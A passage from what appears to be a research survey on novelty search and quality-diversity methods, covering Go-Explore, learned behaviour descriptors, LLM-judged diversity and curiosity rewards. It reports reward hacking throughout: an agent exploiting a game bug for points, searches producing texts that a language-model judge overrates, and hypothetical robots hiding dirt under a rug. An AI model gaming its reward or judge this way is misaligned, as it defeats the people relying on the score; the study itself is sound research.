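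Each comparison used 40 runs, more than most deep learning experiments do, but only one maze. Novelty search behaved much the same under both rewards, as expected of a method that selects for novelty rather than reward, although Segal and Sipper's version also carried the highest-scoring agent of each generation into the next. Both rewards were highest for leaving the maze quickly, which was the wanted behaviour.

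### Go-Explore

Conti and colleagues' methods scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that is hard mainly because its rewards are sparse. A player may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. Pitfall is harder, with 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms. Its rewards are also deceptive, because many actions lose the player a few points, so agents trained on the score learn to stand still or pace near the start.

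The usual remedy for sparse rewards was a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for reaching states it has rarely seen, though random noise can also trigger it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argue that agents trained this way fail for two reasons, which they call *detachment* and *derailment*. In detachment, an agent may explore half of one maze, drift into another, and use up the curiosity reward along the way, so that nothing draws it back to the first. In derailment, the agent adds random actions to what it has learned in order to find new places, and these stop it from returning to a distant place that takes a long, exact sequence of actions to reach.

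Go-Explore deals with both by storing places and returning to them before it explores:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, where a cell is a group of similar game states. Rarely visited cells have a higher chance.
2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Add every new cell, with the route that led to it and the score along the way. If the archive already has the cell, replace its route only with one that scores higher, or that scores the same in fewer steps.

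After many rounds, the best routes are fixed lists of button presses that a small disturbance would ruin. A second phase trains a neural network to match or beat these routes while the game randomly repeats some of the network's actions.

Go-Explore resembles MAP-Elites, but its cells represent places in the game rather than the behaviour of a whole run. It also differs from pure novelty search because it uses the score to choose which route to keep for each cell and which routes to train the network on.

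### What changed when the cells changed

The first version of Go-Explore defined cells in two ways. Without domain knowledge, the program shrank each screen to an 11-by-8 greyscale image with a few brightness levels, and treated screens with the same small image as one cell. With domain knowledge, a cell recorded the character's position and room, and in Montezuma's Revenge also the level and where the character had found its keys.

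On Montezuma's Revenge, 57 of 100 exploration runs with the small images finished the first level, and the average run found 35 rooms. With domain knowledge, every run finished at least seven levels, and the average rose to 238 rooms. On Pitfall, runs with the small images found 22 rooms and earned no reward, while runs with domain knowledge found all 255 rooms.

Ecoffet and colleagues think the images failed on Pitfall because many of its rooms look almost identical but require different actions. Using the room number removed this aliasing.

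Part of the gain came because domain knowledge also changed how the search chose its starting cells. It could give priority to cells with unexplored neighbours and, in Montezuma's Revenge, to cells in the highest level reached so far.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, later let the program adjust the small images as it ran. It takes a sample of recent screens, tries different image sizes and brightness levels, and scores each setting by

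H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1),

where n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the screens spread over the cells, up to a maximum of 1. If T is 1,000, a setting that spreads the screens evenly over 1,000 cells scores 1, and one that spreads them evenly over 4,000 scores ½. This formula uses neither the game's score nor any knowledge of its rules.

| Average score of the trained networks | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
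|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| 2019, small images | 43,763 | no reward found |
| 2019, domain knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2020, adjusted images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2020, domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

Adjusting the images raised the score on Pitfall from zero to slightly above the human average, although other details of the method had changed too. Using the agent's room and position still produced scores about 15 times as high on Pitfall and nearly 40 times as high on Montezuma's Revenge.

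Restoring saved states gives Go-Explore an advantage that a physical robot would not have. The 2020 paper therefore also trained a network to return to each cell by playing the game, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. These scores are much lower than those achieved by restoring states, but far above those of earlier methods.

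A good descriptor was not enough. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and earned a reward only for doing so. PPO with a curiosity reward used the same cells as Go-Explore but never succeeded in 2 billion frames of training. It touched the object and sometimes closed both fingers on it, but not reliably enough to explore further. Go-Explore produced a reliable network in 198 of 200 runs.

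The highest rewards in Pitfall and the shelf task were for collecting treasure and putting the object on the shelf, which were roughly the behaviours wanted. In the shelf task, the agent threw the object onto the shelf in some routes and set it down gently in others. Both earned the same reward, although the difference would matter if the object were a cup.

Go-Explore can also keep a bad route even when the reward is correct. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a busy road. In a simulator where the cars move identically every time, a lucky sequence of steps can take the robot straight across. This route is shorter than the safe one over a bridge and ends in the same cell, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive, but no network can learn to repeat it in real traffic. A version of Go-Explore that has to travel back to each cell through changing traffic would probably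 favour the bridge.

### Quality-diversity methods in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved from evolution towards ordinary reinforcement learning. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah et al., 2026) adapts PPO to train a small population of agents together, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. When the agents learned from images, they performed about as well as agents trained with standard PPO and were substantially more varied. Most earlier quality-diversity methods cannot handle networks as large as the ones these agents used. The paper also tests the method on fine-tuning large language models.

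Other methods use the reward to limit where they look for variety. Offline reinforcement learning trains agents on recorded data without new trials, and *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for variety only among recordings with high value. This avoids collecting many kinds of failure, but it would also discard low-scoring stepping stones, which novelty search was meant to keep.

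*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies a similar limit to language models. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a bonus for how far its meaning is from the nearest other answer in the group, but only if its quality score passes a threshold set for that prompt. The paper argues that rewarding diversity alone is open to reward hacking, since a model can produce answers that differ by being irrelevant, malformed or padded. The threshold only excludes answers with low quality scores, so if the score overrates a fabricated argument, the model can still earn the bonus by fabricating arguments in many different ways.

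Variety has a different use in software testing. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes automated testing of the ice hockey game NHL26, in which an agent gets no reward for behaviour that earlier agents have shown. Each new agent therefore has to find another way to score. An unintended way of scoring is presumably useful to find here, because the developers can fix it.

These methods all rely on a quality score to identify good behaviour. Standard control benchmarks define good performance by their reward, so results on them can't show whether variety protects against a bad reward. Researchers still study deceptive rewards, as in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025).

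### When the maximum is wrong

A direct test of novelty search against a bad proxy would be fairly simple. Researchers would train some agents by novelty and others by reward on a task whose reward has an unwanted maximum, choose the final agents by that reward, and measure them on the true objective. None of these studies did this, and no such experiment has turned up elsewhere, though one may exist.

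In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a program searched over four general-purpose drives for an internal reward that would help PPO learn. On a task the search had not used, the resulting reward worked better than either the task reward alone or a bonus for novelty within each episode. But when the agent had a reset action that the search had never encountered, learning collapsed and the agent did worse than one trained on the task reward alone. This is evidence that a reward that helps exploration need not protect against a shortcut, though the experiment did not use novelty search with an archive.

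Go-Explore found an unintended way to maximize the score in Montezuma's Revenge. Each level ends in a treasure room, and the game normally moves the player to the next level after a while. A little-known bug lets a player who makes a particular sequence of moves stay in the room indefinitely, collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. The highest-scoring route exploited this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that used small images and finished the first level.

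Ecoffet and colleagues wanted an agent that played through the levels, so before training the networks they dropped every route that had not reached the highest level in the archive. This removed the routes with the bug, because a player caught in it can't advance. The archive was varied enough to still contain routes without the bug in all 57 runs, but selecting them required knowing about the bug and checking the level number, which was not part of the small-image cells.

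Better exploration also made the bug easier to find. Most earlier agents never finished the first level, so they had little chance to exploit the treasure room. When the search used domain knowledge, none of the highest-scoring routes used the bug. The search was heavily weighted towards cells in the latest level, with a cell two levels behind getting only a hundredth of the weight, and finishing more levels scored more than collecting gems. This weighting might not have prevented the search from exploiting a higher-scoring bug in the latest level.

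Exploration may still help with bad proxies indirectly, by letting designers use a simpler reward. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward only for arriving is hard to learn from, so designers may add points for getting closer, but such additions are a common cause of reward hacking. The robot might knock over furniture or drive through a wall to collect the extra points. A method that explores well enough can learn from the reward for arriving alone.

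The shelf task supports half of this argument, since Go-Explore learned it from a reward for success alone. Nobody compared the resulting agent with one trained on a more detailed reward to see which caused more damage. A reward for arriving doesn't penalise broken furniture either, so it would remove one incentive for the robot to drive through the wall without giving it a reason not to.

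## Descriptors learned from data or from human and model judgement

Go-Explore did far better on Pitfall when its designers gave it information about which room the character was in. Designers can give that kind of help only if they already know what matters, and the charging robots and the star-shaped maze showed how easily they can be wrong. Several research groups have therefore tried to learn the descriptor, some from earlier tasks or recordings of the robot, and others from a person's or a model's judgement of which behaviours are alike.

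### Learning from mazes already solved

In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016) used one set of mazes to learn a descriptor for others. Their robot has ten on/off sensors and three actions (turn left, turn right, go forward). For each sensor reading and action, the starting descriptor records the fraction of the time the robot took that action when it had that reading. If the robot never had the reading, each action gets ⅓. These numbers describe how a robot responds to its sensors rather than where it ends up, so they mean the same thing in every maze.

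Most of those habits have nothing to do with solving mazes, so the program learns how much each one should count:

1. Run novelty search with the starting descriptor on many training mazes.
2. From every run that reaches the goal within 10,000 evaluations, keep two descriptors, one from the first robot tried and one from the robot that succeeded.
3. Give the k-th number in the descriptor the weight wₖ = average of |sₖ − īₖ|ᵖ over the successful robots, where sₖ is a successful robot's value and īₖ is the average value among the first robots.
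4. Multiply the descriptor by these weights and use it for novelty search in new mazes.

The weights favour habits that distinguish successful robots from beginners. If successful robots differ from beginners by 0.6 on one habit and by 0.05 on another, the first habit gets 12 times the weight of the second when p = 1. Meyerson and colleagues used p = 8, which raises the ratio to about 430 million, so the second habit has practically no effect on the search.

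In tests on 5,000 new mazes of each of six kinds, the learned descriptor solved more mazes of every kind than final position, the unweighted habits, a record of the robot's actions or reward-following did. Its lead was generally larger on the harder kinds. The weights also make sense. Eight of the ten largest are on habits that help a robot escape deceptive places, mostly by moving away from the goal. Nine of the ten smallest nonzero weights are on things a robot would never do on a shortest route.

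The quality of the descriptor depended on the training mazes, though. Two of the six kinds of maze were open at one corner, with a forest outside, and the robots had extra sensors for trees. When the training mazes were closed, no robot met a tree. Every habit involving trees kept its default value of ⅓ in both beginners and successful robots, so its weight was zero and the search later ignored trees. That was ideal here, because the trees were only a distraction. Training in open mazes, where some robots wandered among the trees, gave a weaker descriptor. But after training in closed mazes, the search would also have ignored trees if driving into them had damaged the robot, because no robot had met one during training.

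Designers who use this method still choose the sensors, the training tasks and the test of success, although they no longer pick which features count. In the mazes, success meant reaching the goal. If a proxy replaced that test, robots that exploited the proxy would count as successes, and the weights would favour their behaviour.

### Compressing what a robot records

AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities) needs neither earlier tasks nor a test of success. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, describe a version that uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that squeezes its input down to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The few numbers in the middle serve as the descriptor:

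1. Run each candidate and record a large amount of raw data, such as a photograph of the robot from above.
2. Compress the recording with the autoencoder, by default to ten numbers.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its ten numbers are far enough from those of its nearest neighbour. A candidate that is too close can still get in by performing better than that neighbour.
4. After 10 rounds, then after 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, train the autoencoder further on the recordings in the archive, and recompute every descriptor.

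The last step is difficult because distances between candidates change whenever the autoencoder does, and nobody can say in advance what distance is far enough. Grillotti and Cully's program adjusts the required distance in each round, multiplying it by 1 + K · (archive size − target size). With their K of 0.000005 and a target of 10,000, an archive of 12,000 raises the required distance by 1 percent.

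The AURORA experiments used a maze, a six-legged walking robot and an arm that pushes an air hockey puck, with 20 runs each. The score was the number of cells filled in a 40-by-40 grid of possible final positions. AURORA filled nearly as many cells as a version that used final position as its descriptor. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also reports a very small loss of performance when AURORA replaced a predefined descriptor.

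AURORA also found variety that final position doesn't capture, including more routes by which the puck could reach the same spot and some walking robots that learned to roll onto their backs. In air hockey, however, the best candidates in each cell performed worse than those found using final position.

*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) argues for learning descriptors from data because the right descriptor may not be obvious when nobody knows what a robot can do. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) applies this approach to deceptive rewards.

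The users of AURORA decided what to record, so Grillotti and Cully's claim that it works "without any prior from the users" is hard to accept as it stands. In all three tasks, the final position could be worked out from the recording, which helps to explain why AURORA covered final positions so well. In air hockey, the recording contained only the puck's path, so AURORA could not distinguish between two arms that sent the puck along the same path, even if one moved far more violently.

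### A bump under the rug

The number of values the autoencoder may keep also affects which behaviours AURORA finds. When Grillotti and Cully allowed only two for the walking robot, AURORA still covered the final positions well but found fewer ways for the robot to be tilted. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the recording accurately, so it keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation, which may not be what people care about.

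The household robot from earlier makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the recording consists of two numbers, the robot's final position along a wall and the height of any bump in the rug, both in metres. There are four robots:

| | Final position | Bump in the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner A | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaner B | 4 | 0 |
| Hider A | 0 | 0.02 |
| Hider B | 4 | 0.02 |

The program can keep only one number, a weighted sum of the two, chosen to minimise the average squared error of the rebuilt recording. If it keeps the position, the best single estimate for every bump is 0.01, which is wrong by 0.01 each time, so the error is 0.0001. If it keeps the bump, the best single estimate for every position is 2, and the error is 4. The second error is 40,000 times the first, so the program drops the bump. Cleaner A and hider A then have the same descriptor, an aliasing that no designer chose.

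Allowing two numbers wouldn't help much. The bump would survive, but hider A would be only 0.02 from cleaner A and 4 from hider B, and a search that wants candidates at least half a metre apart would still treat the cleaner and the hider at each position as the same. (A real autoencoder is not limited to weighted sums and could pack both facts into one number, but doing so would reduce the error by only another 0.0001.)

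If the designers had recorded the bump in millimetres, the bumps would be 0 or 20, the error from dropping them would be 100, and the program would keep the bump and drop the position. So the choice of units determines whether the archive separates cleaners from hiders. Designers could rescale every signal to vary equally, but that is also a decision about what matters, and it would give a flickering light bulb as much influence as the rug.

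### Asking people which behaviours look alike

A person who saw the bump would probably consider it important, however small it was. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn a descriptor from judgements of this kind. An evaluator looks at three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program turns each solution into a list of features and learns a projection, a set of weighted sums that reduces the features to two numbers. If the evaluator says that the second solution is more like the first, the training loss is

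max(0, m + D₁₂ − D₁₃),

where D₁₂ and D₁₃ are the distances from the first solution to the second and third, and m is a safety margin. With m = 1, D₁₂ = 3 and D₁₃ = 2, the loss is 2. Training changes the projection until the third solution is at least 1 further away than the second, where the loss reaches zero.

The search algorithm is MAP-Elites. The program collects a quarter of the judgements at the start and the rest after 10, 25 and 50 percent of the run, because early solutions are mostly bad and reveal little about the differences between good ones.

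Ding and colleagues compared this with three alternatives on a robot arm (20 runs) and a deceptive maze (10 runs). The table gives QD-scores, scaled to 100 and calculated from true positions. "Found" includes every solution the search found, and "kept" includes only those in the final archive. For AURORA, the table shows the best score from four versions in each column.

| Source of the descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
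|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Judgements throughout the run | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Judgements before the run only | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

Searching with the learned descriptor found nearly as much as searching with true position, but kept much less of what it found. In the maze, its final archive was no better than AURORA's. Designers who pick an agent from the archive may therefore miss a good one, such as a robot that cleans properly, because the search found it and then discarded it.

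These two tasks also involved no people. A formula produced the "human" judgements by comparing true positions, 1,000 times for the arm and 200 times for the maze. The experiments therefore show that a modest number of comparisons can recover a descriptor somebody already had, but not that people's opinions make a good one. The method tolerated mistakes fairly well. Reversing 5 percent of the arm judgements made no significant difference, and with 20 percent reversed the method still beat AURORA.

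A third task, producing varied pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion, drew on real human opinion. The 10,000 judgements it used came from DreamSim, a model trained on people's ratings of which images look alike. In a blind study with 50 ratings per prompt, 58 percent preferred the resulting set of pictures and 32 percent preferred the most fitting of 2,000 random ones. Two thirds thought the first set was more varied. The study is better evidence than the measured increase in variety, because that increase was also measured with DreamSim.

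*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar method and reports descriptors much closer to what people wanted than those learned from data alone.

Someone still has to decide what the evaluator sees. If the rug is in place and the bump is too small to notice, a person would judge cleaner A and hider A to be more alike than the two cleaners, and training would give them similar descriptors. The same person would group cleaner A with cleaner B if the rug were lifted. The input features also limit what the descriptor can represent. In the maze, the features were the robot's positions over time, and a projection of those positions can't reproduce a judgement that depends on what is under a rug.

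### Language models as judges

A language model can easily be asked about qualities of a story that are hard to express in numbers, such as whether it has a happy ending. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model for almost every part of MAP-Elites. The model writes a new text after seeing a few from the archive. A model then answers a yes-or-no question about whether the text is good, and another question about its character, such as whether it is a romance or a horror story. The probabilities of these answers become the text's quality score and descriptor.

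In one test the model wrote stories about a spy and a politician, and in another it wrote opinions about eating vegetables. Six people rated samples without knowing which method had produced them, and two people read each text.

The model agreed with a human rater on a text's category 73 percent of the time, as often as the two raters agreed with each other. When the raters agreed, the model matched them 82 percent of the time, or 95 percent for texts that neither rater had called neutral. So the model was about as reliable as another person, and most of the disagreements were over borderline texts.

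Human and model ratings of quality generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect reward hacking, in which the search found phrasings that the model overrated. This matters because MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, so a long search tends to end up in this range.

The size of the advantage also depends on the judge. By the model's own scores, the method clearly beat every simpler alternative. When people scored the texts, its QD-score was 0.772, against 0.767 for repeatedly using one fixed prompt with three good examples. They rated the fixed prompt's individual texts slightly higher than the method's (4.1 out of 5, against 3.9).

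Asking a model questions still worked better than measuring distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the embedding version, the researchers scored quality by closeness to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the highest-scoring texts ended up very similar to that phrase. In four matched comparisons, people gave these texts average ratings of 1.3 to 2.3, while texts from the question-and-answer version got 1.7 to 4.3. The variety bonus in *Forty Shades of Blue* also depends on how well embedding distances reflect real differences.

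The designers now influence the descriptors through the questions they ask the model. When they asked whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which most writers would care about. Small changes to the questions also mattered. Adding two, four or eight worked examples to the question about genre reduced the model's agreement with people from 80 percent to between 50 and 67 percent, although the samples were small. The designers also chose unequal cell widths after reading the texts, because equal steps in the model's probabilities did not match equal changes in the writing.

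The researchers suggest letting a model propose the questions too. As a first step, they added a second question halfway through a run, and the final variety came close to that of a run that had used both from the start. But the researchers had written both questions, so it is unclear whether a model would have proposed the one that mattered. The judge models date from 2022 and 2023, and current models' judgements may well match people's more often. The models that write the texts have also improved, which gives the search more ways to get high ratings from a judge.

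### Tasks worth learning

A model can also judge which tasks an agent should practise next. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) builds on an existing method that favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. That method avoids tasks that are too easy or too hard, but there may still be endless tasks that the agent can learn and nobody would want, such as rearranging the cutlery in slightly different ways. OMNI therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the chance of practising the others by 0.001.

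One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 percent of the time. Results are medians over 10 runs.

| Choice of tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 |
| Changing success rate | 55 | 9 |
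| Changing success rate and model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it hardly practised them. These tasks were repetitions such as "collect 7 wood", and an agent that has learned to collect wood has already learned most of what that task requires.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model with a perfect judge and got almost the same results. The judge was perfect by their own definition, which counted the 15 tasks as interesting and the repetitions as boring, and their prompt to the model included examples of how to choose. The test shows that the model can apply a distinction after seeing a few cases of it. It is weaker evidence about whether the model shares people's sense of what is interesting, because no people were asked for their judgements. The model also recognised two other kinds of boring task, combinations of old tasks and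 old tasks under new names.

In a simulated kitchen, where the possible tasks are unlimited, GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote the code that checks for success. One published example is "Slice the potato with the knife". The code checks that the agent has seen the potato, then seen the knife, and that the potato is then sliced, but not that the knife sliced it. This check is a proxy reward, and the agent will train on it without a designer having to review it.

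*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check after a task is written. A model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly different, on the grounds that judging is often easier for models than inventing. This should catch repetitions, but a new task with faulty success code could easily pass.

Zhang and colleagues argue that any formula for novelty or interest is liable to be exploited once a search optimises it, whereas people know what is interesting when they see it. The claim about formulas is well supported. But a search can also optimise a language model's verdict, and the vegetable opinions and spy stories suggest that this verdict can fail in the same way.

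### A person choosing from the screen

Researchers can also leave the judgement to a person throughout the search. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and in 74 generations they produced a recognisable skull. When researchers later made that skull the target of the same algorithm, all 20 automated runs failed to reproduce it in 30,000 generations each. But people get tired and usually give up after 10 to 20 generations.

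*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) uses novelty search for most of the searching between a user's choices. The user looks at the trails that a dozen or so robots have left in a maze, selects the promising ones, and then picks one of three commands. "Step" breeds the selected robots once. "Novelty" runs novelty search from them until it has found enough new behaviours to fill the screen. "Optimize" follows the ordinary reward and is meant for when a robot is close to solving the maze.

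Six users who already knew about novelty search each solved Lehman and Stanley's hard maze five times. They needed 7,481 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone. A run took 32 choices and under seven minutes, including the time users spent looking at the screen, and was 3.5 times faster than the automatic search. Users chose the novelty command 59 percent of the time. Their networks were simpler, averaging 0.5 hidden nodes compared with 3.3.

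Woolley and Stanley tested whether the users' advantage came from being able to see the way through the maze. They ran an automatic search with a reward for passing a series of waypoints along the correct route. It needed 26,954 evaluations, so knowing the route accounts for only a small part of the advantage. They argue that users also noticed things like needless loops in a robot's trail, which would be hard to put into a reward. This is convincing for mazes, but they tested nothing else, and people may have much less to contribute when a behaviour doesn't show up as a line on a map.

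The descriptor in these runs was still final position, chosen by hand. The users replaced only the rule that decides which new behaviours to pursue. Letting users choose is useful against deceptive rewards and could also help against bad proxies, since a user can reject a robot that scores well for the wrong reason. But the users saw only trails, which would look the same whether or not the robot had left dirt under a rug.

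### Whether the bias has gone

Learning a descriptor does reduce how much designers have to know. Pointing a camera at a robot takes less insight than listing the ways its behaviour might vary, and no one had to think in advance of a walking robot lying on its back. People can also often tell that two things look alike without being able to explain why.

Learning does not entirely remove the designer's bias, because a choice made elsewhere decided the outcome in nearly every experiment. Closed training mazes made trees irrelevant, and a question about heroes produced stories with little interaction. These choices can be harder to notice than a hand-written descriptor. A reader can see that the descriptor "final position" leaves out the route, and can object, but can't tell by looking at ten numbers from an autoencoder what they leave out. Grillotti and Cully had to suspect that the robot's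 tilt might matter, and measure it separately, before they could discover that the two-number version was losing it.

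## Experiments in which the quality or novelty score is exploited

In most of the experiments so far, the behaviour that scored highest was roughly what the designers wanted. This was far from true in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve images, with an image classifier's confidence as the quality score. They hoped to evolve recognisable pictures of a thousand kinds of object, but most of the images were unrecognisable, even though the classifier gave many of them confidence scores above 99 percent.

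### Pictures that only a classifier recognises

The main classifier was AlexNet, which had learned from 1.3 million photographs to sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection. For any image it outputs 1,000 confidences that add up to 100 percent. Nguyen and colleagues used the classes as niches:

1. Pick a random image from the archive and change it slightly.
2. Run the classifier on the new image and record its confidence for every class.
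3. In each class where the new image scores higher than the current occupant, replace the occupant.
4. Repeat.

Every image here competes in all 1,000 cells, whereas a candidate in ordinary MAP-Elites belongs to only one. The same network also defines the cells and scores quality, so one error can affect both.

The researchers tried two ways of representing an image. One stores every pixel separately and starts from random static. The other uses a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical or repeating patterns. Visitors to Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with this method. The researchers also ran both versions on a classifier of handwritten digits that misclassified fewer than 1 percent of real digits.

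| Classifier | Representation | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | either | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The median confidence of 88 percent is close to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. Images evolved pixel by pixel scored much lower overall, but still reached 99 percent confidence in 45 classes.

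A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, so an image can score highly if it has a few distinguishing features, even if it shows no object. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the classifier divides the space of possible images into large regions, and that real photographs occupy only a small part of each. If so, an image can lie deep inside the starfish region and look nothing like a photograph. In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, confidence correlates with content over photographs, but the search found images unlike photographs, for which the correlation did not hold.

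Keeping the best-scoring image for each class spread this error through the archive. An image with 99 percent confidence for "starfish" has at most 1 percent left for "baseball", so the search had to find different features for different classes. Sometimes it could adapt features from one class to another, and closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, ended up with similar images. Separate runs found different images for the same class. The archive therefore looked successful by the usual measures, with great variety and high quality in most niches.

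Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images without MAP-Elites, both by evolving images for one class at a time and by following the classifier's gradient. Searching for diversity gave them a larger collection of errors that the classifier was already prone to making.

Retraining the classifier with 9,000 fooling images added as an extra class lowered its median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the extra class, so it had partly learned to reject a style of picture. For a digit classifier, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help, even though fooling images made up a quarter of the training data by the end. Averaging the confidence of three differently built ImageNet classifiers helped somewhat, but evolution still reached 90 percent confidence in 231 classes. These networks are old,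 so the percentages don't show how easily current classifiers can be fooled.

### A television in the maze

A search can also exploit the measure of novelty. Many curiosity rewards measure novelty without a descriptor. A second network learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared error

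‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where xₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action, f is the predicting network and φ turns the next observation into a list of features. Errors are large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the network learns them, so the agent should keep moving on.

Curiosity rewards work surprisingly well in video games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with the curiosity reward alone, and with one choice of features the agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the games. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to make games in which progress leads to new sights. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks creates less predictable patterns, while losing the last life returns the agent to a familiar start. But in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

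The prediction-error reward fails when part of the environment stays unpredictable no matter how long the network trains. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is ½, which gives a squared error of ¼ every time. A television with 200 such pixels therefore always gives the agent a reward of 50 per look, while the reward from a corridor falls with each visit. The agent may get the most reward by staying in front of the television.

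Burda and colleagues built this trap in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a task reward only for reaching it. It never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but usually learned to reach it every time once one was added. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The trap was therefore weaker than the thought experiment suggests, presumably because reaching the goal also earned a reward.

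*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests the trap without a task reward. Half the cells of a 30-by-30 grid show a predictable 200-pixel picture, and the other half show a new random picture on every visit. The test measures how well a network learns to predict the predictable half in 35,000 steps. With one of two curiosity rewards that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the average error on that half was 7.1. This is about the same as the unavoidable error on the random half (√50, or about 7.07), so the network had learned almost nothing about the predictable cells. With Schmidhuber's other reward, the error was 2.9.

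Novelty search could have the same problem with a bad descriptor. If the descriptor were made of the screen's pixels instead of the agent's final position, the television's random pictures would count as new behaviours. Two random black-and-white pictures of 200 pixels differ in about 100 of them on average, so nearly every new picture would be far from everything in the archive, even after the archive had stored many others. To prevent this, the designers have to know what is noise and leave it out of the descriptor.

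*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the attempts to repair curiosity rewards:

- The earliest repair rewards the agent when the prediction error falls over time. The television's error never falls, so watching it should earn nothing.
- Deepak Pathak and colleagues computed the error only on features that help to identify which action the agent took. This removes a television the agent can't affect. It doesn't remove one with a remote control, because the change of picture then reveals the action while the next picture remains unpredictable.
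- Another method trains a network to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights, and uses the imitation error as the reward. The correct output depends only on the current state, so the agent no longer has to predict a random event.
- The paper's own approach is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible noise.

*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) compares two kinds of curiosity in simulated mazes where some blocks change to random colours at every step. Curiosity about hidden states, the agent's internal estimates of its situation, was more resilient to this noise than curiosity about observations.

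These repairs deal with things the agent can't learn to predict. They don't solve the problem OMNI addresses, which is that an agent can also spend its time learning things nobody cares about. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error might leave the television and then spend a long time memorising the wallpaper.

### Correct answers followed by padding

Language models have a different reason to need novelty. Reinforcement learning improves their answers but often makes them repetitive. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model on reward alone and asked it 100 times to recommend a city, it chose Tokyo 97 times. Their method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), adds a reward for varied answers:

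1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, usually four.
2. Turn each into an embedding, here a vector of length 1.
3. Make a table of the similarities between every pair of vectors and compute its determinant, which is the squared volume the vectors span.
4. Add α times the logarithm of the determinant to the answers' quality rewards, where α sets how much diversity counts.

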